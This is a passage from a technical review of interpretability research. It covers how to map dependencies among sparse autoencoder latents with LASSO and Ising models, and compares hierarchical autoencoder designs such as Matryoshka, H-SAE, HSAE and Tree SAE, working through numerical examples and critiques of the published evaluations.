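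The LASSO can also make mistakes with perfectly Gaussian data, including one that matters for hierarchies. Suppose two general latents each equal 0.6 times one specific latent, plus 0.6 times a second, plus independent noise. All four have the same variance, and the two specific latents are independent. Given the specific latents, the general ones are unrelated, so the true graph has no edge between them. But their correlation with each other is 0.72, while their correlation with either specific latent is only 0.6. Each is therefore the best single predictor of the other, and the LASSO connects them at any penalty that leaves them with any edges. The strict rule doesn't help because both regressions produce the same false edge. Meinshausen and Bühlmann exclude such cases by assumption, and they proved that without this assumption, more data makes the error more certain.

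Near-duplicate latents cause the opposite problem. Suppose two copies have a correlation of 0.95 with each other and 0.5 with a third latent. When the regression for one copy includes the other, the third latent's coefficient falls from 0.5 to 0.03, and a penalty of 0.2 removes it. The copies stay connected to each other but lose their edges to all other latents, which may be why so many duplicates formed tiny separate groups in the map of Gemma 2 27B.

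Screening limits which edges the regression can find. A pair with no correlation fails the screen even if its partial correlation is strong, as in the example of capital letters. Screening also limits which other latents the regression can control for. Suppose no single latent represents recipes, but 50 latents each have a correlation of 0.2 with that topic and are otherwise unrelated. Controlling for all 50 would lower the partial correlation of flour and ovens from 0.36 to 0.15. But each of the 50 has a correlation of only 0.12 with flour, so a screen for the strongest candidates may drop them all and leave the edge at 0.36. The researcher therefore describes the map as a refinement of the correlations that passed the screen, not a separate finding.

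The shuffled copies can't reveal these errors, because shuffling each latent separately removes both direct and indirect dependence. An indirect edge that the regression failed to remove therefore looks as significant as a direct one. A result that exceeds this null model supports only the weakest claim about modules, that latents are dependent in some way. To test a single edge between B and C, researchers could replace B with values simulated from all the other latents except C. If the regression still finds the edge, something other than direct dependence must be producing it.

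The error rate, 3.5% overall, may also be much higher for some latents than for others. If the false edges in the 30 shuffled copies were spread evenly over all 8.6 billion pairs, only about two would appear twice. The expected number is 1,981, so false edges probably concentrate on certain latents or on certain pairs that pass the screen.

An edge that appears in all 30 repeats is not necessarily faithful to the model, because every repeat uses the same SAE, collection of text and regression. A systematic error like the one between the two general latents would recur each time. Requiring edges to appear in every repeat also favors frequent latents, which have enough activations in every sample. This probably explains why the most stable groups mostly concern grammar.

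The latents may not be repeatable either. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* estimates how likely each latent is to reappear in a separately trained SAE and finds that the stable ones carry most of the information for reconstruction and prediction. *Understanding Language Models 2* argues that researchers should check whether latents are repeatable before looking for causal structure among them. Correlations in the text can also distort the latents before anyone maps them, as shown by the hedging experiments and by toy experiments in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025).

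### Treating latents as on or off

Since most activations are zero, a natural alternative is to record only whether each latent is active. The standard model for dependence between such yes-or-no variables is the Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets. With $x_i = 1$ for an active latent and 0 for an inactive one, it gives a pattern of activity the probability

$$P(x) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i x_i + \sum_{i<j}\theta_{ij}\,x_i x_j\Big)$$

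Here $h_i$ controls how often latent $i$ is active, and $\theta_{ij}$ is the edge between $i$ and $j$. If the model fits, $\theta_{ij}$ is zero exactly when the two latents are independent given the rest. This doesn't require a Gaussian assumption. Researchers can estimate $\theta_{ij}$ much as before, using an L1-penalized logistic regression for each latent instead of a linear one.

Logistic regression adds up effects on the log-odds of being active, so it can represent the case where B and C require two other latents to be active. Each of those latents can raise the log-odds by a large amount, from a baseline so low that one alone is not enough. The false edge between B and C then disappears. More complicated rules, such as "exactly one of these two is active", would still need extra terms.

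An Ising model would also treat rare latents differently. The rare child in the earlier example, present on 0.1% of inputs and always with its parent, had a phi of only 0.05. Without a penalty, an Ising model would give this pair an infinitely strong edge, because the child never occurs alone. Pairs that never occur together would have equally strong negative edges. Detecting these negative edges still takes a lot of data. If two latents are each active on one token in 400, never seeing them together becomes surprising only after about 480,000 tokens.

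An Ising model would record only whether each latent is active, not how strongly. In the co-activation cluster for "of", this would discard the relative strengths that distinguished "many of" from "almost all of". An Ising model would also be a poor fit for a TopK SAE that always has exactly $k$ latents active. The states of all the other latents would then determine the last one, so every latent would depend on every other, regardless of the text or the language model.

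### Direction and hierarchy

Neither partial correlations nor Ising models give edges a direction. Using latents from different layers can add one, since earlier layers can affect later ones but not the reverse. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a LASSO to predict each latent in a later layer from the latents in an earlier one. This needs only recorded activations, so it takes much less compute than changing latents one at a time.

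Yin and colleagues tested the method on InterpBench, a benchmark with known circuits, using 16 synthetic cases and one real language task. It recovered the circuits about as accurately as methods that estimate the effect of interventions. This is good evidence that regression can find real connections, but the test used the networks' own components, not SAE latents. For latents, the evidence that the method finds interpretable connections comes from a case study in which the correct connections are unknown. Yin and colleagues do not claim that the method measures the causal effect of each edge. An earlier latent could predict a later one because both depend on something the first SAE failed to represent.

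Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, tried to find the direction of dependence between latents within one layer of GPT-2 Medium. They trained SAEs with 256 latents on reasoning questions, took the 64 most active latents, and fitted a linear model that predicts each from the others, with a penalty on cycles. The graphs had 226 to 260 edges. They evaluated the graphs by comparing the effect of ablating latents with many outgoing edges to that of ablating random latents. The average ratio was 5.7, compared with 1.0 when they chose both sets at random.

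However, Meherab and colleagues computed these ablations by setting a latent to zero in the fitted linear model, not in GPT-2 itself. A latent with no outgoing edges has no effect in that model by definition, and they acknowledge that many of the random latents had none. The score therefore describes the graph and does not test whether GPT-2 uses the graph's edges. The directions of the edges are also doubtful, because an SAE computes all the latents of a layer from the same activation vector, not from one another.

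A map whose edges have no direction can still suggest a hierarchy. Suppose a parent is present on 25% of inputs, and each of two children is present on a random fifth of those. The children have a correlation of 0.16, but their partial correlation given the parent is zero. If the SAE represents all three features faithfully, the map links the parent to each child but doesn't link the children to each other. A feature in this central position is only a candidate for a parent, because a common cause of any kind can produce the same shape.

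Absorption removes even this clue. If the two children never occur together and each has absorbed the parent's direction, the parent latent is active only on the remaining 15% of inputs. Its correlation with each child latent is then −0.10, and its partial correlation given the other child is also −0.10. Although conditioning can remove a misleading edge, it can't restore one between two latents that the SAE has made mutually exclusive.

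## Autoencoders that learn parents and children

Several researchers have changed the SAE itself, rather than mapping its latents after training, so that it learns general and specific latents together. Some of their designs draw on a theory of how language models represent general and specific concepts.

### The geometry of general and specific concepts

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied the last step of a language model, which turns the final activation vector into a probability for each possible next token. Every token $y$ has a vector $\gamma(y)$, called its unembedding, and the model scores the token by the dot product of this vector with the final activation. Park and colleagues first transformed the unembeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening:

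$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,(\gamma(y) - \mathrm{E}[\gamma])$$

They then looked for a vector $\ell$ for each concept. Adding the vector for "animal" to the final activation should make animal words more likely, but it should not make mammals more likely relative to birds. Otherwise the vector would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal". If a vector meets this requirement perfectly, every animal word has the same dot product with it, and with a suitable choice of origin every other word has a dot product of zero. Park and colleagues proved that, when the vectors have the right lengths,

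$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

The child's vector is therefore the parent's vector plus a perpendicular refinement. For example, "animal" could be $(2, 0, 0)$, "mammal" $(2, 1, 0)$ and "bird" $(2, 0, 1)$. The vectors for "mammal" and "bird" have a cosine similarity of 0.8 because both contain the vector for "animal". Park and colleagues suggested that SAEs may struggle to separate such similar vectors, and that the parent and the refinements would make a cleaner dictionary.

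They tested the theory on Gemma 2B, an earlier model than Gemma 2 2B, with 593 groups of nouns from WordNet. They estimated a vector for each group from 70% of its words, scaled so that words in the group should have a projection of 1 and other words 0. The held-out words in the group had projections near 1, and random words near 0. When they shuffled the unembeddings among the tokens, the held-out words' projections also fell to about 0. The cosine similarity between a parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to zero, as the theory predicts. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were similar.

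However, unrelated vectors in a space with many dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argued that the result would hold for arbitrary concepts. If a model has no more tokens than dimensions, whitening can make all the unembeddings exactly perpendicular. Suppose there are six tokens, a to f, with perpendicular vectors of length 1. Let a, b and c be "bleggs", and let a also be a "lant", a kind of blegg. If the vector for "blegg" is the average of a, b and c, its dot product with the difference between "lant" and "blegg" is $1/3 - 1/3 = 0$. (Golechha and colleagues write the vector as a sum, but the dot product is zero only with the average.) The same would be true of any other grouping of the tokens.

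Gemma 2B has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening cannot make all its unembeddings perpendicular. But random directions in that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, with a cosine similarity typically within about 0.02 of zero. Golechha and colleagues repeated the plots with categories of random objects and with a random unembedding matrix, and found the same perpendicular patterns. They also found that words for joy were perpendicular to the vector for sadness, and argued that opposites should point in opposite directions. This second finding is less damaging, because words for joy are outside the category of sadness, and the theory predicts that words outside a category have a projection of zero on its vector.

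Park and colleagues used two controls for the effect of high dimension. In the first, they replaced the parent with a random group, and the cosine similarity was far from zero. This control is weak because unrelated concepts should give a value far from zero. If the child and the random parent have perpendicular vectors of equal length, the cosine similarity between the parent's vector and the child's vector minus the parent's is −0.71. The true parent also contains all of the child's words, and this overlap alone can produce a value near zero. The second control addressed the overlap by estimating each group's vector from its own random 70% of words. The similarity then fell to about −0.2 for shuffled unembeddings but stayed near zero for the real ones.

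That control and the held-out words are the best evidence for the theory, because there is no reason to expect a vector fitted to a nonsense category to identify the category's other members. They show that the words in a WordNet group share a direction. The right angle adds little evidence, since it follows largely from how the vectors are defined and estimated.

Park and colleagues also added the difference between the "animal" and "plant" vectors to the final activation. This raised the scores of animal words relative to plant words by 5.1 on average, and changed the scores of reptile words relative to mammal words by only −0.06. But the scores are dot products, so adding the vector changes each word's score by the same amount for every text, and the test measures the same geometry in another way. Their method also works only at the final layer, and they left open the geometry of inner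 layers. Researchers usually train SAEs on inner layers, so the theory can motivate an SAE design but doesn't show that the design fits the activations.

### Five designs

Matryoshka SAEs and matching-pursuit SAEs, both from 2025, change how a single dictionary learns or selects its latents. The other three designs record parent-child links between latents. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, 2025) attached a small SAE to each latent of a larger one and called the result an H-SAE. Luo, Zhan and colleagues (*From Atoms to Trees*, 2026) trained four linked SAEs of increasing size and called the result an HSAE, without the hyphen. Cao and colleagues built a tree into a single dictionary.

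| Design | How a child gets its parent | Can the child be active without its parent? | What the child contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | The design records no parents | Yes | An addition to what earlier latents reconstruct |
| Matching-pursuit SAE | The design records no parents | Yes | Part of what earlier choices left over |
| H-SAE (Muchane and colleagues) | Fixed before training | No | An addition to the parent |
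| HSAE (Luo and colleagues) | By similarity, with regular updates | Yes | A replacement for the parent in a finer reconstruction |
| Tree SAE (Cao and colleagues) | By the parent's need for more children | No | An addition to the parent |

A design imposes a tree if it would return one for any data, and finds a tree if the data could have led to a different result. Most of the designs do some of both, so it is useful to ask which properties of the tree come from the design and which come from the data.

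### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE is named after Russian nesting dolls. It keeps its latents in a fixed order and has to reconstruct the input several times, using more of them each time. As *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes it, the designer chooses a set $M$ of increasing sizes, and training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2$$

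where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone. The design also limits how many latents are active. The earliest latents take part in every reconstruction and have to do reasonably well by themselves, which encourages them to represent broad, frequent features.

The earlier example of absorption, with a child feature present on 5% of inputs, shows why this helps. If the parent latent comes first and the child latent second, the autoencoder reconstructs the input once from the parent latent alone and once from both. The reconstruction from both is perfect with or without absorption. With the parent latent alone, the faithful solution misses the child feature on 5% of inputs, so the average squared error is 0.05. In the absorbed solution, the parent latent is inactive on those inputs and the reconstruction misses both features, so the error is 0.10. Absorption lowers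 the average summed activation by only 0.029, so it lowers the total loss only if the weight on the activation penalty is above about 1.7.

Nested dictionaries can still hedge. In the same example, changing the first latent's direction from $p$ to $p + 0.12c$ lowers the sum of the two errors from 0.050 to 0.044, before any sparsity penalty.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports that Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B substantially reduce absorption, splitting and composition compared with other designs, with competitive reconstructions. But some latents remain redundant or composite, and the useful ones vary between training runs.

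The paper tried to find a stable set of latents by training in seven cycles. After each cycle, it selected the latents that contributed most to the model's predictions and kept their encoder vectors fixed in the next cycle. It chose from the latents already fixed and those in the smallest nested dictionary, adding latents until they accounted for 90% of the total contribution. Of the roughly 65,000 latents in the dictionary, only 197 were selected after both of the last two cycles. Even this overlap partly reflects the procedure, because the selected encoder vectors were kept fixed.

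A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents but does not arrange them in a tree, so after training a researcher has to search for pairs in which a later latent refines an earlier one. The order is also only a rough guide to generality. A latent belongs near the start if it greatly reduces the average error, and a narrow feature that is strong and very common, such as one for commas, could reduce it as much as a general feature.

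### Matching-pursuit SAEs

Matching-pursuit SAEs replace the usual encoder with matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing that chooses latents one at a time:

1. Start with the whole activation vector as the residual, the part that still needs reconstructing.
2. Choose the latent whose decoder vector has the largest dot product with the residual.
3. Subtract that latent's contribution from the residual.
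4. Repeat until the residual is small enough or the number of latents reaches a limit.

If decoder vectors have length 1, each subtraction leaves a residual perpendicular to the decoder vector of the latent just chosen. The next choice therefore depends only on what that latent did not explain. Suppose two latents' decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and the input is exactly the first latent's decoder vector. An ordinary encoder whose rows match the decoder vectors would give activations of 1 and 0.9. Matching pursuit chooses the first latent, which leaves a residual of zero, so it never uses the second.

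This procedure fits the geometry that Park and colleagues proposed. If the input is the "mammal" vector $(2, 1, 0)$ and the dictionary contains the directions $(1, 0, 0)$ for "animal" and $(0, 1, 0)$ for its refinement, the algorithm chooses "animal" first and then the refinement. But if the dictionary also has a latent pointing along $(2, 1, 0)$, its dot product with the input is 2.24, compared with 2 for "animal", so the algorithm chooses it first and stops. The "animal" latent then stays inactive on a mammal, so choosing latents in sequence does not prevent absorption.

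Tests of matching-pursuit SAEs have given mixed results. Cao and colleagues report that Costa and colleagues, who proposed the design, used it to recover a hierarchy in artificial data that neither a standard SAE nor a Matryoshka SAE fully reconstructed. But when Cao and colleagues ran their own experiments on GPT-2 Small, matching-pursuit SAEs were clearly worse than TopK SAEs on absorption and splitting. They gave the best reconstructions of any design tested, but their latents were less interpretable and more similar to one another. The artificial data had known parents and children, whereas training on real activations may favor whichever latents reduce the residual fastest.

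Matching pursuit imposes less structure than the other designs and doesn't produce a tree. The order in which it selects latents can change with each input, so one latent can come before another on one token and after it on the next.

### The H-SAE of Muchane and colleagues

Muchane and colleagues based their design on the geometry of Park and colleagues, and Park was a co-author. On that account, a model represents "dog" with one direction for whether the concept is present and a small subspace for the breed. An H-SAE has a matching pair of parts. Its top level is a TopK SAE, and each top-level latent $j$ has a small SAE of its own, called an expert, with 16 or 64 sublatents. The expert works in a space of only four or eight dimensions. The reconstruction is

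$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} \left(z_j d_j + \Pi_j^{\text{up}}\,\mathrm{SAE}_j(\Pi_j^{\text{down}} x)\right)$$

where $z_j$ and $d_j$ are the top-level latent's activation and decoder vector, and the two matrices $\Pi_j$ convert vectors into the small space and back. An expert runs only if its top-level latent is active, and it uses just one sublatent at a time. For a passage about a corgi, the top level could add the direction for "dog", and the expert could add what distinguishes a corgi from other dogs.

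The loss includes a term, with a weight of 0.1, for the error of the reconstruction made from the top-level latents alone. Without this term, a top-level latent could act as a switch for its expert and have no meaning of its own. Another term is meant to discourage redundant top-level latents. Muchane and colleagues were unsure whether it did, but it kept latents from becoming permanently inactive.

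The H-SAEs were trained on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, collected from Wikipedia articles in many languages. They reconstructed activations considerably better than standard SAEs with the same number of top-level latents, and they added little computation because only 32 experts run on each token. One H-SAE matched a standard SAE that needed four times as much computation. But with one sublatent for each of the 32 active experts, an H-SAE can have 64 active latents, while the standard SAE has 32. Some of the improvement may therefore come from using more latents on each token rather than from the hierarchy.

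H-SAEs also had less absorption on the first-letter task, and it increased more slowly as the dictionary grew. To check for duplicate latents, the researchers translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German, and compared the eight most active latents on the last token. English and French versions shared about 3.8 of the eight on average in an H-SAE, compared with 3.1 in a standard SAE. The overlap was larger in the H-SAE for all six pairs of languages. This moderate improvement suggests that some top-level latents represent a meaning rather than a word in one language.

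Many of the learned families make sense. A latent for marriage has sublatents for divorce, engagement and marriage itself, and a latent for question words has sublatents for "what", "where" and "who". But the relation between the levels varies. A latent for the Bay Area has a sublatent for Stanford, which is a place in the Bay Area rather than a kind of Bay Area, and a latent for airports has one sublatent for airports in the United States and another for airport size.

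The H-SAE's design imposes much of the tree. A sublatent can never be active without its parent, and two siblings can never be active together. Every top-level latent has the same number of sublatents, whether or not the feature has natural subdivisions. If a property such as "Stanford" belongs under both the Bay Area and universities, the H-SAE has to learn it twice.

Training determines what each sublatent represents and how strongly it is used. When Muchane and colleagues trained an H-SAE on the unembeddings of Gemma 2 2B, sublatents were only weakly active for most words, but for "Chicago" a sublatent for Midwestern states was strongly active under a top-level latent for US states. Differences like this could come from the data, since the design does not specify which words need a subdivision.

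### The HSAE of Luo and colleagues

Luo and colleagues treat feature splitting as evidence of a hierarchy and try to record that hierarchy. Their HSAE consists of four JumpReLU SAEs with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. Each SAE independently reconstructs the whole activation vector. A latent can have several children in the next larger SAE, but no more than one parent.

This makes a child different from a sublatent in an H-SAE. A "dog" latent in the smaller SAE cannot supply the general direction for a child latent for "corgi". That direction has to come from the child's own decoder vector or from other latents at the same level. Each level describes the same activation separately, and the children replace their parent in the finer description.

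A parent-child loss links the levels. Let $f_i(x)$ be the vector that latent $i$ adds to its SAE's reconstruction, which is its activation times its decoder vector, and let $C_i$ be its set of children. For each parent, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PC},i}(x) = \Big\|f_i(x) - \sum_{j \in C_i} f_j(x)\Big\|^2$$

The total loss is the sum of the four ordinary SAE losses plus $\rho$ times the sum of these terms, with $\rho = 0.01$.

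Suppose a parent latent adds $p$ and its only active child adds $p + c$, where $p$ and $c$ are perpendicular and have length 1. The parent-child loss is then 1. It would be 2 if the parent were inactive, so the loss encourages the parent to be active when its child is. But the loss reaches zero only if the child adds exactly what the parent adds, so it also discourages the child from being specific. The loss's low weight limits this effect, because dropping $c$ would reduce the weighted loss by only 0.01 and increase the reconstruction error at the child's level by 1.

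Training alternates between two stages. In the first, gradient descent adjusts the latents for 5,000 steps while their parents stay fixed. In the second, each latent's new parent becomes the latent in the next smaller SAE with the most similar encoder vector. The 20% of latents with the weakest matches get no parent. Using decoder vectors or co-activation instead of encoder vectors gave nearly the same results.

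During training, the method also randomly exchanges parents and children. It calculates each SAE's loss with

$$\tilde{f}_i(x) = z_i f_i(x) + (1 - z_i)\sum_{j \in C_i} f_j(x)$$

in place of $f_i(x)$, where $z_i$ is 1 with probability $r$ and 0 otherwise. Luo and colleagues set $r$ to 5%. As printed, this formula would keep the parent only 5% of the time and substitute its children the other 95%. That is probably a slip. They also write that setting both $\rho$ and $r$ to zero would give independent SAEs, but in the printed formula $r = 0$ would always substitute the children. The two statements agree if $r$ is the chance of substitution, so the children most likely replace the parent 5% of the time.

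On layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, the HSAE learned some plausible trees. A latent for time has one child for daily timescales and another for longer ones. The daily latent has separate children for "today" and "tonight", for the word "day", and for parts of the day such as morning and afternoon.

Luo and colleagues measured how well children account for their parents by predicting that a parent is active whenever at least one of its children is. The Hamming distance, which counts the wrong predictions, was 21.3 for the HSAE and 36.1 for four independently trained SAEs whose latents were assigned parents afterwards by the same similarity rule. Removing the parent-child loss from the HSAE raised the distance to 29.7, while removing the random exchange raised it only to about 22.2, so most of the improvement came from the parent-child loss.

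The improvement was smaller on the basic test of a hierarchy, whether a child is active only when its parent is. In the HSAE, a parent was active on 77% of the inputs that activated its child, compared with 66% for the independent SAEs. In the HSAE for one layer of Qwen3-4B, the figure was only 35%, compared with 31% for its baseline, so a child was usually active without its assigned parent.

The independent SAEs provide the better evidence of a hierarchy in the activations. They weren't trained to fit a tree, yet the parent was active 66% of the time that its child was. With about 50 of 2,048 latents active at the top level, an average latent there would be active only about 2% of the time that an unrelated one was. The 66% figure also needs some caution, because the rule pairs latents with similar encoder vectors, which tend to be active on the same inputs anyway. Training latents to fit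 their assigned places raised the figure to 77%, which shows that the method works but isn't evidence that the model has a tree.

The same applies to the shape of the tree. When Luo and colleagues allowed each parent at most two children, the Hamming distance rose to 22.8, and they concluded that concepts in language models naturally have more than two branches. But the difference is small, and fewer children tend to cover less of a parent's activity whatever the data look like. Giving every latent a parent, including the 20% with the weakest matches, raised the distance to 24.0.

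The HSAE reduced absorption, although this was not an explicit aim. Luo and colleagues report one minus the usual absorption score, so higher is better. At 16,384 latents, the HSAE scored 0.922 and the independent SAE 0.844, which means the HSAE cut measured absorption from about 16% to 8%. At 2,048 latents, where there was little absorption to reduce, the HSAE scored slightly lower than the independent SAE, 0.983 against 0.988. Its reconstructions were about as accurate as the independent SAE's at every size.

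### Activation coverage and its failures

Researchers who search for parents and children among trained latents usually rely on what Cao and colleagues call activation coverage. For a possible parent $p$ and child $c$, it is

$$\frac{\text{number of inputs on which both are active}}{\text{number of inputs on which } c \text{ is active}}$$

A pair counts as parent and child if this share is above a threshold. The 77% for the HSAE is the average coverage of its assigned pairs.

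Cao and colleagues found two ways in which coverage can be perfect for unrelated latents. The first occurs when one latent is active too often. In one of their SAEs, a latent with no clear meaning was active on about 20% of tokens, and its decoder vector closely matched the direction in which the activations vary most. Most of the interpretable latents were active only when it was, so coverage made it look like their parent.

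The other failure involves weak activations. A latent for time, which responded to words such as "today" and "morning", had perfect coverage of three other latents. Two were special cases of time, but the third responded to political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent was also active on these words, but only at low values that seemed unrelated to its meaning. Coverage counts any value above zero as active, so a weak, accidental activation counts as much as a strong one.

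To exclude such pairs, Cao and colleagues added a reconstruction condition. They train a linear probe to recognize the tokens on which the child latent is active and take the probe's direction $d^*$ as the direction of the child concept. The score is

$$S = \min(d^* \cdot d_c,\; d^* \cdot d_p)$$

where $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the two decoder vectors. Both latents have to help reconstruct the child concept for the score to be high. If the child concept's direction is $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ and the decoder vectors are $p$ and $c$, the score is 0.71. If the child concept is perpendicular to the supposed parent, as politics should roughly be to time, the score is about zero.

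The child's encoder vector cannot replace the probe, because when the parent already supplies the general direction, the child's encoder learns to respond only to the rest. Its vector is then nearly perpendicular to the parent's decoder vector, even in a correct pair.

Neither condition is sufficient alone. In one case, a latent for number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" matched the direction for "Monday" better than the time latent did, because the prefix latent responds to similar tokens. Using reconstruction alone would have made it the parent. Requiring both conditions still excludes absorbed children, which can meet the reconstruction condition without meeting the coverage condition.

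A weakness of the condition is that the probe learns from the child latent's activations, so $d^*$ is the direction of whatever that latent detects, whether or not the model uses a corresponding feature.

### Tree SAE

Cao and colleagues designed Tree SAE to satisfy both conditions. It divides one dictionary into two or four layers, which are levels of generality and not layers of the language model. Each latent has one parent in an earlier layer or is attached to an artificial root that is always active. A gate sets a child's activation to zero whenever its parent is inactive:

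$$f_c^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_c(x) & \text{if } f_p^*(x) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This guarantees perfect coverage. For the reconstruction condition, Tree SAE uses the same kind of loss as a Matryoshka SAE. The first layer by itself must reconstruct the input, the first two layers must reconstruct it together, and so on. A parent therefore has to contribute to the reconstruction before its children can add anything.

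Cao and colleagues prove that this loss leads to a high reconstruction score, but only in an idealized case with one parent, one child and a single true direction. Even then, the parent may learn the child's concept directly and leave the child with nothing to represent. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that trained Tree SAEs still contain pairs that violate the condition.

A fixed tree also wastes latents, because a child whose parent is rarely active gets little training. Tree SAE therefore moves children during training. It defines a parent's capacity as the total reconstruction loss on the inputs where that parent is active. It then assigns new places one at a time, each to the parent with the most capacity per child, counting the new child. With capacities of 9, 4 and 2 and four children to place, the parents get three, one and none. Tree SAE fills these places with latents that have been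 inactive for more than 10 million tokens. It repeats the process every 3,000 steps at first and less often later. Halfway through training, it moves the remaining inactive latents to the root, where no gate restricts them.

The reallocation rule moves spare latents to parents that are active often or reconstruct poorly, regardless of meaning. Each latent then learns something useful on the inputs where its new parent is active. The number of children under a parent therefore reflects where the SAE has the most error left to explain, and shouldn't be read as the number of kinds the model distinguishes. Training still determines what the children represent. In one tree, a general latent had latents for company names below it, and latents for narrower cases below those.

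The main experiments used layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 latents and an L0 between 32 and 80. Tree SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs had about the same amount of absorption and splitting, and both had less than TopK SAEs. Tree SAEs were slightly worse than Matryoshka SAEs on composition but reconstructed activations better than both Matryoshka and TopK SAEs. With 6,144 latents, Tree SAEs outperformed Matryoshka SAEs on absorption, splitting and composition. Children of the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time, so they were not copies of each other.

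To compare hierarchies, Cao and colleagues sampled 100 possible parents from the more active half of each dictionary and looked for their children. A pair passed if it met the coverage condition and both decoder vectors were among the five that best matched the child's probe direction. A much higher share of pairs passed in Tree SAEs than in the other designs. The test somewhat favors Tree SAEs, because the gate guarantees coverage for every pair in their trees and the loss encourages pairs to meet the second condition. When they ignored the recorded tree and searched the same Tree SAEs by coverage, they found nearly as many passing pairs. The design seems to help mainly by changing which latents the SAE learns, and the explicit edges add only a little.

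The rigid tree can also leave latents that are never active. Cao and colleagues state that Tree SAEs have many more of these than other SAEs, although one of their experiments shows almost none after 40,000 training steps. The difference probably comes from an auxiliary loss that trains inactive latents on the remaining error. That experiment applied the loss to all four layers, though one layer still had 8% inactive latents without reallocation. The main experiments applied it only to the first layer, which improved reconstruction but left more latents inactive. Cao and colleagues suggest a softer gate that would let a child be partly active without its parent. Coverage would then no longer be guaranteed, so it could be tested against the data.

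## Whether the learned hierarchies are meaningful

The designers of hierarchical SAEs have mostly tested their own designs with their own measures, and have shown the hierarchies with selected examples. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on six designs, using images instead of text.

Four of the designs are the standard TopK SAE, the Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionaries, the matching-pursuit SAE and the H-SAE of Muchane and colleagues. Another is a Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity, from *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). It reconstructs each input several times from the same dictionary, with more latents active each time. The last is EWG-SAE, from *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization* by Li and Ren. It divides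 the latents into groups with different sparsity penalties.

Grandien and colleagues trained each design on representations from three models. CLIP learns to match images with captions, DINOv2 learns from images alone, and Gemma-4 E2B is a language model that also accepts images. Each input was a vector for a whole image in CLIP and DINOv2, but for one patch of an image in Gemma-4. Each SAE had about 6,144 latents, and the tests counted the 64 most active on each input.

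### Seven requirements

Grandien and colleagues count any specific aspect of a general concept as its child, so a latent for tennis rackets can be the child of a latent for tennis even though a racket is not a kind of tennis. They propose seven requirements for such a parent-child pair.

| Requirement | In the example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Both latents respond to something people can recognize | How similar a latent's images are to each other |
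| Hierarchical abstractness | "Tennis racket" is more specific than "tennis" | Share of pairs in which the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Sibling similarity | "Tennis racket" and "tennis serve" are related | Similarity between the average images of two children |
| Activation implication | If the racket latent is active, so is the tennis latent | Formula below |
| Activation dominance | The tennis latent is at least as active as the racket latent | Formula below |
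| Frequent refinement | If the tennis latent is active, at least one of its children usually is too | Share of the parent's inputs with an active child |
| Conditional correlation | The tennis latent is more active when its children are more active | Formula below |

Let $a_p$ and $a_c$ be the activations of the parent and the child, and let $A_p$ and $A_c$ be 1 if the latent is active and 0 if it isn't. The formulas are as follows, and the first is the same as activation coverage:

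$$\text{implication} = P(A_p = 1 \mid A_c = 1)$$

$$\text{dominance} = P(a_p \ge a_c \mid A_p = 1,\ A_c = 1)$$

$$\text{conditional correlation} = \rho\Big(a_p,\ \max_{c \in C(p)} a_c\Big)$$

where $C(p)$ is the set of the parent's children and $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of raw values. The correlation covers only inputs with at least one active child.

Dominance and conditional correlation further assume that an activation is the strength of the evidence for a concept. But if features are directions, an activation is the amount of a direction in the vector, and a model could well represent rackets more strongly than tennis. Grandien and colleagues note that a child should sometimes be more active than its parent, since a photograph may clearly show an egg without showing whether it came from a chicken. They therefore expect these two requirements to hold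 on average, not for every image.

The scores for abstractness and sibling similarity were tested on ImageNet, whose classes already form a hierarchy taken from WordNet. The child scored as more specific than its parent in 94% of pairs, so the similarity of a category's images is a reasonable measure of how specific it is. But this works only for coherent categories. A latent that responds to an arbitrary mixture of images also looks abstract, because its images have little in common.

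### From activations to a graph

The H-SAE records its own parents and children. For the other designs, Grandien and colleagues built a graph with a method from Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*. For each possible parent $p$ and child $c$, it computes

$$C_{pc} = \frac{\sum_{x:\ \text{both active}} a_c(x)}{\sum_{x:\ c\ \text{active}} a_c(x)}$$

and draws an edge if the result is at least 0.9. This is the probability that the parent is active when the child is, with each input weighted by the child's activation. Suppose the racket latent has an activation of 1 on eight images and 0.1 on two others, and the tennis latent is active only on the first eight. The unweighted probability is 0.8, but the weighted one is $8/8.2 = 0.98$, so the pair gets an edge.

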